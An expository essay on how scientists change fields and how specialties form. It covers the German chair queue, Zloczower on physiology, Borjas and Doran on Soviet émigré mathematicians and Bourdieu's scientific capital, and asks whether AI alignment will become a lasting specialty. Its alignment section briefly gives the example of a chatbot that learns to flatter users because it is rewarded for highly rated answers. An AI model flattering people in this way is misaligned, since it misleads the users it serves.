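# Why scientists change fields and how new specialties form: the sociological theories and what they predict for AI alignment

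## Fields, careers and recognition in science

Sociologists of science study how scientists train, find posts, judge one another's work and form communities. Since the 1960s they have tried to explain why some researchers leave the field they trained in, and how scattered people with similar interests sometimes form a new field with its own students and jobs. Several of their classic cases come from nineteenth-century German universities. The same questions now arise for AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, because its researchers have come from other fields.

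### Three sizes of field

"Field" can mean anything from physics to the study of a single protein. Sociologists need more precise terms because a physics department and a group of forty protein specialists hire, teach and break up differently.

A discipline is a broad field with its own departments, degrees and job market, such as physics or psychology. Björn Hammarfelt argues in an encyclopedia article that this organisational side distinguishes a discipline from a topic or a domain. He quotes a circular but useful definition by the sociologist Stephen Turner, who says a discipline exists where people with degrees of a certain name hold the posts that award degrees of that name, and where universities hire one another's graduates. Some sociologists also require a discipline to be large enough. Jerry Jacobs counts physics because the vast majority of American colleges teach it, but doubts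 that astronomy qualifies because most do not.

A specialty is a smaller community, within or between disciplines, whose members work on shared problems and read, cite and train one another. They tend to attend the same conferences and publish in the same journals. A research area is a set of related problems, whether or not the people working on them form a community.

Library and information science, for example, is a discipline, with its own departments and degrees. Within it, bibliometrics is a specialty, whose members study science by counting publications and citations and often publish in the *Journal of Informetrics*. Designing citation indicators is a research area within bibliometrics, and a physicist or a university administrator can work on it for a month without joining the specialty or the discipline.

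Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2019), in *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications*, measured these levels. They grouped about 31 million articles from the Web of Science, a citation database, into topics according to which articles cite which, and then grouped the topics into specialties. Journals classified under library and information science contained 16,278 of the articles from 2011 to 2015. The largest specialty in those journals was academic librarianship, with 2,779 articles, followed by bibliometrics, with 1,865. The whole bibliometrics cluster held 4,357 articles, more than half of them in journals classified under other subjects, so a specialty can span more than one discipline.

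Sjögårde and Ahlgren found that the median specialty across all the sciences produced 742 articles in 2015, and the middle 80 per cent produced between 187 and 2,040. These sizes depend heavily on how they sorted articles into specialties. They adjusted the sorting until it best matched a set of journals that had each published between 28 and 194 articles in a year, assuming that such a journal serves roughly one specialty. They judge the match good because about half of a typical journal's articles fell into two specialties. But the best match scored 0.205 on an index where 1 means identical, and a sorting with specialties about a third larger scored 0.204. The figures therefore give an order of magnitude for the size of a specialty but do not identify a natural boundary.

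Estimates of how many researchers make up a specialty are also uncertain. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn put the core of a specialty at around 100 researchers. The philosopher Brad Wray later estimated 250 to 600, as Hammarfelt reports, and Sjögårde and Ahlgren cite an estimate of about 1,000. A reasonable picture is a few hundred people, most of whom know one another's names from reference lists.

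### Recognition as pay

Scientists seldom earn money from a paper. They give the manuscript to a journal, and some pay to have it printed. Warren Hagstrom, in *The Scientific Community* (1965), explained this as an exchange in which scientists supply information to their colleagues and receive recognition in return. Recognition ranges from a citation to a Nobel prize. He argued that salaries and other material rewards matter mainly because they reinforce this exchange.

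The sociologist Robert Merton's article *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) describes how recognition leads to more recognition. When colleagues think well of a scientist's work, universities and funders give that scientist better facilities, which make further work easier and so bring more recognition. This produces a ranking in which some scientists have far better chances than others, even if nobody plans it. *The Stick and the Carrot* (2010), a post about publishing incentives on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen, compares reputation to a currency that can be exchanged for jobs, grants and editorial positions.

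Recognition also attracts students. Nicholas Mullins, a sociologist who studied how scientific groups grow, observed that only a few scientists in any field ever have graduate students, and that those few usually carry out most of the research (quoted in Harvey, *Social Research Glossary*, 2012). Students provide labour, but they also matter because a scientist without them leaves nobody to carry on a line of work.

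Scientists do not always receive recognition in proportion to their contributions. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her repeatedly that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that someone unknown made at the same time. He named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more. Merton found the laureates credible because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. But interviews with laureates cannot show how often the effect occurs or how much it harms less famous scientists. Merton also cites Diana Crane's finding that highly productive scientists at a major university won recognition more often than equally productive scientists at a lesser one. However, Stephen and Jonathan Cole found that American physicists gained more recognition from the quality of their papers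 than from the number, so recognition also depended partly on merit.

All of this depends on colleagues being able to tell good work from bad, which they can do because they share what Kuhn called a paradigm. A paradigm is a set of solved problems that students learn from, together with the theories, methods and standards those solutions teach. While it holds, scientists work on puzzles they assume have an answer, and they follow rules about what counts as an acceptable one. When too many results don't fit, the community may go through a crisis and adopt a new paradigm.

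The people who share these standards are usually members of the same specialty. *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty by Combining Key Sources, Title Words* (2017) similarly defines the members of a specialty as one another's peers and potential reviewers. A scientist who changes specialty therefore moves away from many of the people best able to vouch for their earlier work.

### The queue for posts

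Merton noticed that the highest honours come in fixed numbers. The French Academy has forty seats, and the writers who never got one include Descartes, Molière and Proust. Merton said they occupied a "forty-first chair", meaning that the shortage of seats excluded most of them, more than any bad judgment by the Academy. Ordinary academic jobs work in much the same way. Many people qualify for the few top posts, so a candidate's prospects depend on the number of people ahead as well as on the candidate's own work.

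German universities of the 1800s had an especially strict form of this queue. They were also very influential abroad, because Germany led the world in chemistry, physics and medicine until 1933 and many countries copied its union of teaching with research. *The coming of age of the academic career* (Waaijer, 2015) traces the ranks. After the doctorate, a would-be professor wrote a second dissertation for the habilitation, which gave the right to teach at a university. The candidate then became a *Privatdozent*, or private lecturer, who lectured and did research independently but drew no salary and lived on students' fees or family money. Extraordinary professors ranked above private lecturers and usually worked on a narrow subject. Some were paid, and others had only the title. Ordinary professors ranked highest, and each held a chair in a broad subject, normally the only chair in that subject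 at the university.

The chairholders also had much control over the private lecturers below them. In Prussia, the professors of the faculty decided whether to admit a private lecturer and only had to notify the minister, according to *Present Organisation of the German Universities*. *Universities in Imperial Austria, 1848–1918* reports that private lecturers in Austria's related system needed permission to use demonstration materials and seminar libraries that the full professors held. They could teach only the subject in the syllabus they had submitted for the habilitation, and needed the ministry's approval to widen it.

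Candidates waited a long time for a professorship because each university had only one chair per subject. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that twenty universities each have one chair in physiology, and that each professor holds it for twenty-five years. On average, 0.8 chairs fall vacant each year. If each professor brings one student through the habilitation every five years, four new candidates join the queue annually. The queue grows by about three people a year until some give up, the state founds new chairs, or a few candidates find a chair in another subject. Experimental psychology, the best-known case in this literature, arose among people who moved to another subject.

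Scientists wait longer for a professorship when higher education grows slowly. Waaijer found that the chances of a German with a doctorate becoming a professor rose from 1953 to 1965, when higher education was expanding quickly, and fell afterwards as expansion slowed. In the older system, an excellent researcher who had found no higher post could remain an assistant, and some assistants ran whole departments without the title.

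### Why people move and why communities last

Whether a scientist changes fields depends on how long the queue is in their current field, what posts exist elsewhere, and how much standing they would keep after moving. The survival of a specialty is a separate question. Every member eventually retires, dies or loses interest, so the specialty continues only if somebody trains successors and somebody hires them.

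In Mullins's account of how groups develop, a group becomes a specialty once it has regular training and regular recruitment into posts that institutions recognise as belonging to it. Before then, as Harvey explains, its members depend on personal ties and joint papers, in the kind of informal network sociologists call an invisible college. Mullins thought that most groups never become specialties.

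Many scientists can move into a subject without forming a specialty. Suppose three hundred physicists begin to publish on the spread of epidemics. They keep their posts in physics departments, their students take physics degrees, and when the grants end most of them return to their earlier work. Ten years later there are plenty of papers but nobody whose job is to continue the research. Library and information science, by contrast, began with people from literary studies, psychology, sociology, management and computer science, as Hammarfelt recounts, and developed into a discipline of its own, with graduates who could fill its posts. There are also specialties that train enough students to keep going for decades while hardly anyone enters from outside.

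The quality of a scientific community's ideas is not enough to decide whether it survives. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whom Hammarfelt cites, held that institutions can sustain a discipline for a time when its theory runs into trouble, and that a theory can outlive its institution if scientists elsewhere take it up. From here on, "a lasting specialty" means one that trains its own members, hires them as specialists in that field, and replaces them when they leave.

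### AI alignment and AI safety

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and limits that their developers or users intend. Developers train current systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn something they did not intend. For example, a chatbot rewarded for answers that people rate highly may learn to flatter them. Alignment researchers try to detect such outcomes, understand how training produces them, and change the training to prevent them.

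AI safety is broader than alignment. It also includes testing whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, safeguards that stop people from misusing a system that does exactly what its user asks, and, by some definitions, work on law and policy. Any estimate of how many people work on safety therefore depends on the definition used.

The sociological theories apply to alignment because the area draws people trained in computer science, physics, mathematics, neuroscience or philosophy. Possible reasons for their moves, according to these theories, range from a long wait for advancement in their original field to the chance to carry their reputation into a new one. Whether alignment will train and hire its own next generation of researchers is a separate question.

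The theories fit AI alignment imperfectly. The classic studies describe professors, but much alignment research happens in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI or in small non-profit groups, where nobody has to wait for a chairholder to retire and an employer can create or dissolve a team in a month. Hammarfelt notes that disciplines seem to matter less in fields where much of the research happens outside universities. Some of what kept older specialties alive, above all the steady supply of students, may have to come from somewhere else.

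## Crowded job markets as a reason to leave a field

A field is crowded when it has more qualified people than job openings or rewarding problems. The simplest explanation of why scientists leave a field is that, as competition for jobs grows, those with the least to lose start to look at other fields. These are usually young scientists and those still without a job.

### Openings and candidates

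In the earlier invented example, twenty universities each have one physiology professor, who keeps the chair for twenty-five years. This leaves 0.8 vacancies a year for four new candidates, so each has a 20 per cent chance of ever getting a chair. If governments also create one new chair every two years, there are 1.3 openings a year, and the chance rises to about 33 per cent. An expansion of only 2.5 per cent a year therefore improves a candidate's prospects by more than half. When the expansion stops, the chance falls back to about 20 per cent, even though no professor has lost a post and the candidates are as good as before.

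The drop can be much worse if the professors are close in age. Suppose physiology is new, and the twenty universities create their chairs over a single decade, two a year, and appoint people in their thirties. During that decade half of the candidates get a chair. For the next fifteen years nobody retires, and the sixty people who qualify have almost nothing to apply for. A student who chose physiology for its apparently good prospects might finish training just after the last chair was filled.

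Someone in that position can wait as a private lecturer, leave science, move to another country or change subject. Changing subject makes sense only if the odds elsewhere are enough better to justify the effort of learning a new field.

### Physiology in nineteenth-century Germany

Awraham Zloczower studied German physiology in a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which appeared as *Career opportunities and the growth of scientific discovery in 19th century Germany* (1966). He argued that the field flourished while universities were creating separate chairs for it, because the chairs drew ambitious young scientists. Once nearly every university had its professor of physiology, newcomers had much less opportunity, and some of the ablest turned to newer specialties.

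The sociologist Joseph Ben-David made this part of a wider theory of German science. He thought that universities in the many German states competed for scholars, which pushed them to found chairs in new subjects and so made research in those subjects a career. He and Randall Collins later used the blocked careers in physiology to help explain why Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, took a chair in philosophy.

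Later counts of institutes allow a rough check on Zloczower's account. Habinek (2016), in *The Politics of Innovation*, traced research institutes in 22 life-science disciplines at eighteen German universities between 1770 and 1890. A professor directed every institute in his data, so the number of institutes is a reasonable proxy for the number of senior posts. The first physiology institute at these universities opened in 1821, and by 1850 there were twelve. At one per university, that left room for only about six more, and by the end of the century nearly every university had one. Anatomy institutes spread earlier, with thirteen in 1810 and eighteen in 1850.

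The young physiology institutes also recruited many outsiders. Only a quarter of their directors in 1850 had come from a post in physiology, while half of the anatomy directors had come from anatomy. This is what one would expect if fields with new posts and few trained people recruit more from their neighbours than fields that have been full for decades.

These figures fit the first half of Zloczower's argument, that posts multiplied and then reached a ceiling. They do not show that the ceiling made people leave.

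The mechanism also depends on a labour market in which scientists normally stay in one subject. Habinek explains that eighteenth-century German medical professors did not usually do so. A professor might teach introductory topics such as physiology and the history of medicine, then move up by seniority to anatomy or surgery when a better-paid chair came free. Because everybody expected to change subject, a shortage of posts in one was not a special reason to leave it.

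Scholars could queue for jobs in a single discipline only after universities began to hire specialists, and to hire them from one another. *State-building and the Origins of Disciplinary Specialization in Nineteenth Century Germany* uses appointments of full professors in the life sciences between 1770 and 1880 to date this change. Until the 1840s, university reforms led professors to concentrate on research but not to specialise in a single discipline. Outside Prussia, Baden and Bavaria, universities kept favouring their own students until relatively late in the century. The paper attributes the rise of disciplines to the political integration of the German territories and to rapidly growing enrolments late in the century. If this is right, Zloczower's mechanism describes the later nineteenth century much better than the earlier.

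### When the good problems run out

Michael Mulkay, a British sociologist who wrote about migration between research areas in the 1970s, described a different kind of crowding. In his account, scientists enter a new area because it has important unsolved problems. The first arrivals solve many of them. Later arrivals end up confirming or refining other people's results, and their colleagues give them less recognition. They then look for an area where the techniques they know could still produce something important.

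Even a professor with a secure post can be beaten to a discovery. If ten groups are searching for the same enzyme, nine will be beaten to publication, whether or not their leaders have tenure. Creating another post in the area would worsen the competition by adding an eleventh group.

If scientists leave a crowded field because posts are scarce, those who already have one should stay, whereas many of them should leave too if the problems have become less rewarding. In practice the two causes are hard to tell apart, because a successful area tends to fill up with people and run out of its best problems at about the same time. It would help to find a case in which many researchers suddenly entered an area for reasons unrelated to the state of its problems.

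### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, studied what American mathematicians did when Soviet colleagues arrived after the end of the Soviet Union. More than 1,000 mathematicians, about a tenth of the Soviet total, left after 1992, and around a third of them eventually settled in the United States. These arrivals increased the number of American mathematicians by only 1.1 per cent, but they were productive, and the increase measured by published papers was 3.4 per cent.

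Economists call this a natural experiment, because events outside the researchers' control affected otherwise similar people differently. Neither side had expected the borders to open, so Americans who chose their specialties before 1992 could not have been trying to avoid the newcomers. Soviet mathematicians had worked in relative isolation for decades and were strong in particular fields. Partial and ordinary differential equations made up almost 18 per cent of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5 per cent of American ones. Some Americans therefore faced many more new competitors than others did.

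Borjas and Doran followed 78,684 American mathematicians and their 711,497 papers from 1940 to 2009, using the American Mathematical Society's database, which assigns each paper to one of 73 fields. They called the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". They used each mathematician's first published paper as a stand-in for the dissertation and measured how often later papers fell in the other group. To decide which fields were exposed, they used the specialties of all Soviet mathematicians before 1992 rather than only those who emigrated, because American universities might have picked émigrés in fields that were already doing well.

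They set this up with a simple model. A larger group of mathematicians in a field produces more ideas, and the others in the field can build on them. This is the spillover effect. A larger group also competes for the same posts, journals and attention, so that each additional mathematician adds less. This is diminishing returns. The change in the productivity of Soviet-style work compared with American-style work is

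(θ − 1/σ) × (m_S − m_A)

where m_S and m_A are the percentage increases in the number of mathematicians of each style, θ is the strength of spillovers within a field, and σ measures how easily mathematicians in one field can substitute for those in another. The term 1/σ is the competitive loss. With invented values of θ = 0.1 and σ = 4, and a Soviet-style workforce that grows by ten percentage points more than the American-style one, relative productivity falls by 1.5 per cent. If θ were larger than 1/σ, the newcomers would raise it.

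In this model, universities can eventually add enough posts to match the larger workforce, which reverses the average loss to mathematicians. The gap between the two groups of fields remains because the extra posts help everyone equally.

In the model, a mathematician who worked in a Soviet-style field before 1992 presumably preferred it to the alternatives. They will leave only if the newcomers' net effect is negative and outweighs the difficulty of moving, which includes learning new methods and finding new collaborators. By the same reasoning, a mathematician in an American-style field will move towards the émigrés only if spillovers are large enough to outweigh that difficulty. Borjas and Doran could therefore infer from the direction of movement whether competition or spillovers had the stronger effect, without measuring anyone's true productivity, which counts of papers and citations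 may miss.

### How far the mathematicians moved

American mathematicians moved away from the émigrés' fields. In the 1980s, those who had started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers outside them. That share began to rise quickly after the influx and peaked at about 50 per cent by 2005. Those who had started in American-style fields wrote about 20 per cent of their papers in Soviet-style ones throughout, perhaps slightly fewer after 1992. Borjas and Doran compared each mathematician's papers before and after 1992, adjusting for years of experience and general trends. They found that the émigrés' arrival was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance that a mathematician who had started in Soviet-style fields would write outside them.

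A division into two groups is crude, because a move from differential equations to complex analysis doesn't count as a move when both are on the Soviet list. The paper therefore also measures distance in two ways.

The first measure scores each paper by the share of Soviet papers that were in its field, which was 0.104 for partial differential equations and 0.028 for functions of a complex variable. A mathematician who switches from the first field to the second therefore moves 0.076 away from Soviet mathematics. After 1992, mathematicians moved an extra distance from their starting points equal to roughly a tenth of their initial score, so those whose dissertations scored higher moved further.

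The second measure uses citations. It counts field g as far from field f if papers in f cite one another much more often than they cite papers in g. The scale runs from 0, for staying in the same field, to 1, for moving to the field that f cites least. On this scale, the later papers of Soviet-style mathematicians were 0.043 further from their dissertations after 1992. The increase is small partly because most distances between fields are close to 1. The median distance between two fields of mathematics is 0.99, and only the closest 2 per cent of pairs are at 0.75 or less.

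The results also hold under other definitions of a Soviet-style field, such as fields that were much more popular in the Soviet Union than in the United States. A more serious concern is that these fields may have been going out of fashion everywhere. Borjas and Doran checked this against mathematicians in the rest of the world, where the émigrés raised the supply of mathematics by 2.0 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent in the United States. The chance that mathematicians there would write outside Soviet-style fields also rose, by 9.4 percentage points. In the United States it rose by 3.1 points more, so most of the shift seen there also happened abroad.

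The paper then roughly estimates how much of the American rise the émigrés caused. If the extra 1.4 per cent of supply caused the extra 3.1 points, the whole 3.4 per cent would account for about 7.5 points, well over half of the 12-point rise. This assumes that changes in mathematical fashion affected all countries equally and that the effect grows in proportion to the number of arrivals. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but the émigrés probably caused less than the full 12 points.

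New American mathematicians also reacted. The share of their first papers in Soviet-style fields fell from 32.7 per cent in 1989 to about 22 per cent in 2007. After 1992, it fell by 5.5 percentage points more than the share abroad. They had not yet built up skills in any field, so they could avoid the crowded ones without having to switch fields.

### Jobs or problems?

Academic posts were scarce. Borjas and Doran cite a 1991–92 hiring survey that attributed the very high unemployment among new mathematics doctorates partly to the hiring of people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, who made up 13 per cent of new faculty. Zloczower's mechanism was therefore affecting newcomers to the field.

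But people with secure jobs also moved. The study approximates tenure by counting anyone who had been publishing for at least ten years by 1992 as tenured. On one measure, the chance of publishing for the first time in the other group of fields, the effect was 21.6 points for an untenured mathematician with almost no earlier output, and tenure reduced it by 3.5 points. On the main measure, the chance that any given paper fell outside the original group, tenure made no detectable difference. If mathematicians had been moving mainly because they feared for their jobs, tenure should have prevented most of the movement. It seems more likely that many left because they now had more rivals for results, journal space and attention, which is closer to Mulkay's explanation.

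Borjas and Doran use "diminishing returns" to cover both competition for jobs and competition for problems, without separating the two. Their results do rule out the idea that most American mathematicians gained from having more experts nearby.

The effect was smaller for mathematicians who had published more papers per year before 1992, and it disappeared at around the 99th percentile of output. These top mathematicians may have stayed because moving was especially hard for them or because they learned the most from the émigrés. The authors think the second is more likely, because the most productive mathematicians took less time than others to publish after switching fields. After the influx, an ordinary mathematician leaving a Soviet-style field for the first time took 5.1 years to publish the next paper, up from 2.3 before. This may be because many people were trying to enter the same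 new fields at once, or because slow progress came first and prompted the move. The study can't show which explanation is right.

According to the paper, universities are unusual employers. Tenure protects existing professors, and demand for mathematicians does not grow much when more of them arrive. The same influx might have had very different effects in a market where employers could create jobs for the newcomers.

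### Money that follows competition

A project on the history of the life sciences seems to point the other way. According to Linköping University, it covered 22 research areas in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century. Using records of scientists' funding, research and social networks, the researchers found that scientists and officials both treated success in the academic job market as the main sign of an area's future value. Attention, resources and prestige went to the areas where competition was already most intense. According to the university's summary, academic science is good at developing promising ideas close to what it already does, but may overlook more distant ones.

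The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to judge the size of the effect or how the project measured competition. Habinek's more detailed German data show something similar. Between 1810 and 1850, about two-thirds of new life-science institutes went to physiology, zoology and comparative anatomy, the disciplines that regularly exchanged staff with one another and with anatomy. Agricultural chemistry and physiological chemistry had little contact with that group and only five institutes between them in 1850. Later in the century, when universities founded fewer institutes, the new ones tended to go to the universities and disciplines already best placed.

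The life-science project found that crowded areas attract resources, while Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved out of them. The findings differ partly because the two studies cover different people. Borjas and Doran follow individual researchers deciding what to work on next, whereas the life-science project largely covers people and institutions that award posts or grants. A ministry that sees thirty good candidates apply for six posts may conclude that the subject is important and fund two more. The unsuccessful candidates may respond to the same competition by moving to another subject.

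Whether people leave a crowded field also depends on the supply of posts. In the example above, the ministry's decision raises each candidate's chance from 20 to about 27 per cent, which may be enough to keep people in the field and attract others. German universities were adding life-science institutes for much of the nineteenth century, so competition and opportunity could grow together. American mathematics in the 1990s had a sudden influx of people without a matching increase in posts. Strong competition gives most people a reason to leave only when it comes from a shortage of new jobs, rather than from many people wanting the jobs that are opening.

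The two findings would conflict if American universities and funders had moved posts into the Soviet-style fields after 1992 and mathematicians had left anyway. Borjas and Doran did not track posts by field. They argue that differences in grant funding are unlikely to explain their results, since mathematicians rarely need grants to prove theorems, and the fall in output they had found among competing Americans in an earlier paper remained when they allowed for separate trends in each field. I would read the two findings together as a cycle in which competition attracts posts, posts attract people, and crowding begins to drive people out when the posts stop coming, though neither study tests this.

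### Grant cuts since 2025

A field can also become crowded without newcomers if its resources shrink. In 2025 the United States government cancelled thousands of research grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. In Borjas and Doran's model, posts and equipment count as capital, and a cut in capital lowers what each researcher can produce, much as an influx of people does.

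Early evidence on how scientists responded is mostly about moving abroad. In a poll that *Nature* published in March 2025, about three-quarters of some 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the United States. Readers chose whether to answer, and considering a move is much easier than making one. In May 2025, the European Commission announced 500 million euros to attract researchers over the following two years. Emigration figures are weak evidence of whether scientists are changing fields, because a biologist who moves from Boston to Paris may keep the same research topic. They would also miss many of the people who do switch, since the mathematicians who changed topics in response to the Soviet influx often did so without moving.

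### Where people go

Crowding gives people a reason to leave a field, but it does not explain which less crowded field they choose. An American who left differential equations in 1995 could choose among 63 American-style fields, and the main estimates do not distinguish between them. Measured by citations, almost all pairs of fields are about equally far apart, so citation distance does little to narrow the choice.

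The shortage of chairs in physiology cannot explain why Wundt ended up in philosophy. A young German physiologist without a chair could most easily have moved to a neighbouring subject such as zoology or pathology, or gone into medical practice. Contacts between fields may explain why some scientists chose the new fields they did. Habinek's talk *Field Formation in Intellectual Networks* (2016) reports that new life-science disciplines did well when universities recruited one another's people into them and when other disciplines recognised them.

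## Prestige differences between fields and what newcomers carry with them

Prestige may also influence which field a scientist moves to. Biologists may treat a physicist's training as a sign of ability when the physicist takes up a biological problem, while a philosopher who takes up the same problem may have to show that their training is relevant. The status gradient is the difference in prestige between the field a scientist leaves and the field they enter. To test whether it affects careers, sociologists first need a way to tell which of two fields has more prestige.

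### Which field ranks higher

In the 1830s the French philosopher Auguste Comte ordered the sciences from mathematics and astronomy through physics, chemistry and physiology to sociology. People have since read this order as a ranking, and one common justification is that physicists agree on what is true and which work is good, while sociologists do not. The American sociologist Stephen Cole tested this in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983). He separated the core of a science, which textbooks teach and almost nobody disputes, from the research frontier, where new results appear. Physicists seem to share a larger core than sociologists, but Cole found that natural scientists disagreed about as much as social scientists at the frontier, for instance when they refereed grant applications. Physicists' prestige may therefore come partly from their larger core, but not from agreeing more about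 new work.

Economists are a partial exception. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied panels that award fellowships across several disciplines. She found that economists shared more uniform standards than most other panellists, were more confident in judging other fields, and were more likely to vote together. Historians agreed almost as much about what makes good history but were more open to other criteria when they judged other disciplines. Economists' agreement may help them in other fields, since outsiders can easily find out what economists think and cite it, even if they disagree with it.

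*The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) counts the references in the leading American journals of economics, sociology and political science from 2000 to 2009. Sociologists in the *American Sociological Review* gave 2.3 per cent of their references to the top 25 economics journals, while economists in the *American Economic Review* gave 0.3 per cent of theirs to the top 25 sociology journals. Political scientists gave 4.1 per cent to economics, and economists gave 0.8 per cent to political science. Over the decade, the sociologists cited the economist Gary Becker 41 times, while the economists cited Pierre Bourdieu, the most-cited name in American sociology, once.

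Part of this gap exists because economists publish more, so others have more economics to cite. The economics journal printed 907 papers in those years and the sociology journal 399, a little over two to one, but the citation gap is nearly eight to one. Fourcade and colleagues also left out books, which matter more in sociology.

Hiring can also reveal a ranking. Department A ranks above department B if B often hires A's graduates but A rarely hires B's. The sociologist Shin-Kap Han applied this method to seven disciplines in the 1990s and found that departments hired only from departments of equal or higher rank. The pattern was strongest in economics and weakest in psychology and sociology. Han ranked departments within a discipline, though, and there is less evidence on hiring between disciplines. A 2004 survey found 549 people with economics doctorates teaching in the top 20 American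 business schools, against 637 in the top 20 economics departments. Fourcade and colleagues don't count the business-school graduates who went the other way, so the figure shows demand for economists but doesn't quite prove that they outrank their business-school colleagues.

Pay is the simplest measure of prestige. In 2012, American university teachers of economics earned $103,000 on average, and teachers of sociology earned $76,000. The top tenth of economists earned $160,000, and the top tenth of sociologists earned $118,000.

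Economists outrank sociologists on all these measures, but other pairs of fields are harder to order. Economists earn more than physicists and mathematicians, yet for much of the twentieth century they modelled their work on physics. A field can rank above another in pay but below it in intellectual standing, so a claim that someone moved "down" means little unless we know which measure it uses.

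Economists' opinion of their own field is also evidence. In a survey from the early 2000s, 77 per cent of graduate students in elite economics programmes called economics the most scientific of the social sciences. In a 2006 survey of American professors, 57 per cent of economists rejected the idea that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from one discipline, compared with 25 per cent of sociologists and 9 per cent of psychologists. The pollsters approached only 100 people in each field and 44 per cent of the economists replied, so the 57 per cent is about 25 people.

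### Scientific capital

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered an explanation of why such rankings matter to individuals. He described a scientific field as a set of positions whose occupants compete for scientific authority. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique* (1975), he defined this authority as an inseparable combination of technical ability and social power. On this view, a scientist with authority does good experiments and also has the standing to say what a good experiment is.

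Scientific capital is Bourdieu's term for the recognised standing that gives a scientist this authority. It resembles Hagstrom's recognition, which scientists receive in exchange for results, but Bourdieu stresses who grants it. In a mature science only other specialists can judge a result, and because they are competing with its author for the same authority, they have good reason to examine it closely before giving credit. *El campo científico* (Bourdieu 1976), the Spanish translation of a slightly later version, adds that a scientist who bypasses these specialists and appeals to the public loses credit with them, as physicists did when they announced discoveries in the *New York Times* before a journal had printed them.

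Capital accumulates much as Merton described, and Bourdieu traces this back to school marks and the choice of university. He also thought capital shapes ambition, so that a scientist with a degree from a famous institution aims at harder and more prestigious problems, partly because other people expect it.

Bourdieu explains migration much as Mulkay does, by the falling rewards in crowded areas, but in a footnote he extends the argument to whole fields. He suggests that a scientist can take capital from one field to a socially inferior one and expect a larger return there, because the competition is weaker.

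Suppose that a leading position in physics is worth 10 units of recognition and that a capable young physicist has a 5 per cent chance of getting one. The expected value of staying is 0.5. A leading position in biology is worth only 6 units, but a physicist whom biologists take seriously has a 20 per cent chance of getting one, so the expected value of moving is 1.2. If biologists see no merit in the physics training, the chance falls to perhaps 5 per cent and the expected value of moving to 0.3. Whether the physicist gains by moving therefore depends almost entirely on how much biologists value training in physics.

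### What a migrant can convert

Bourdieu later separated two components of scientific capital in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991). One is the recognition that competitors grant for particular successes. The other is the authority that an institution confers, for example through a degree or a professorship. A migrant can usually bring a professor's title along, because universities everywhere understand it. Recognition from competitors is harder to move, because the people who granted it stay behind in the old field.

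Methods are often the easiest thing for scientists to carry into a new field. Walter Goad, a physicist at Los Alamos, had used computers for the data-heavy calculations behind the hydrogen bomb, and he saw that biologists would need similar methods to store and compare DNA sequences. With the backing of a laboratory that gave its senior scientists unusual freedom, he helped persuade the National Institutes of Health to fund GenBank, the public sequence database. Goad met little resistance, according to *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, the introduction by Dietrich and the historian Oren Harman to a book of case studies. Biologists already saw the problem as theirs, and Goad's method solved it without requiring them to change their minds about biology.

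Well-placed supporters can make up for a newcomer's lack of standing in a field. George Price had trained in nuclear chemistry and worked on computers and as a magazine writer before he turned to evolutionary theory in London. He walked into a department at University College London with an equation and left within the hour with an honorary position. The biologist Bill Hamilton then used a ruse to get the editor of *Nature* to publish Price's paper, and John Maynard Smith wrote a joint paper with Price that applied game theory to fights between animals. R. A. Fisher, who came to genetics from mathematics, had the support of Charles Darwin's son Leonard. When Karl Pearson turned down Fisher's 1918 paper on inheritance for his journal *Biometrika*, Leonard Darwin helped Fisher publish it elsewhere. He also arranged monthly stipends for Fisher.

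Several people have to accept a migrant's capital, and they may disagree. An employer may value a title that referees disregard. One respected insider may persuade an editor but not the rest of the field.

Bourdieu says that scientists acquire a feel for their field, a practised sense of which questions matter and which are a waste of time. He argues that admission to a new field therefore requires "a metamorphosis of the newcomer", who has to take seriously things that seemed trivial before. For example, a physicist who is used to ignoring exceptions may join biologists who have spent their careers studying them. Scientists who change fields lose the benefit of their old feel for what matters, and this loss is hard to show on an application.

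### Moving down, across and up

By the conventional ranking of fields, the physicists who entered biology in the 1940s and 1950s were moving down in prestige, though Harman and Dietrich do not rank the fields their subjects came from. The physiologists who took chairs in philosophy, discussed in the next section, made a similar move. Such migrants can keep their old identity because it is an advantage. Erwin Schrödinger gave his 1943 lectures on the question "What is life?" as a physicist, and explained heredity in terms from physics and chemistry. Some of his borrowings caused confusion, but his idea of a genetic code proved fruitful.

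Hosts often resent people who arrive in this way. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a leading geneticist, remarked that biologists who also gather facts generalise better than specialists in speculation. Fourcade and colleagues describe how sociologists and political scientists see economists who take up subjects such as the family. The economists may ask for guidance at first and even work with researchers in the field, but they tend to use their own techniques and learn little from their hosts, who regard them as colonists.

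Between fields of similar standing, a migrant's old title neither helps nor hurts, so more depends on the work itself. François Jacob moved from the genetics of bacteria to the development of the mouse. Both are parts of biology, and he had no higher authority to invoke. He sent two members of his laboratory to learn mammalian embryology from specialists and bring the skills back. Ilya Metchnikoff had a harder time when he moved from embryology to immunology. Although the fields had similar standing, he and his new colleagues misunderstood each other. He thought of immunity as part of how an organism develops and keeps its identity, whereas the chemists and microbiologists wanted to identify the substances that fight infection. They had no background in development and took little interest in his questions.

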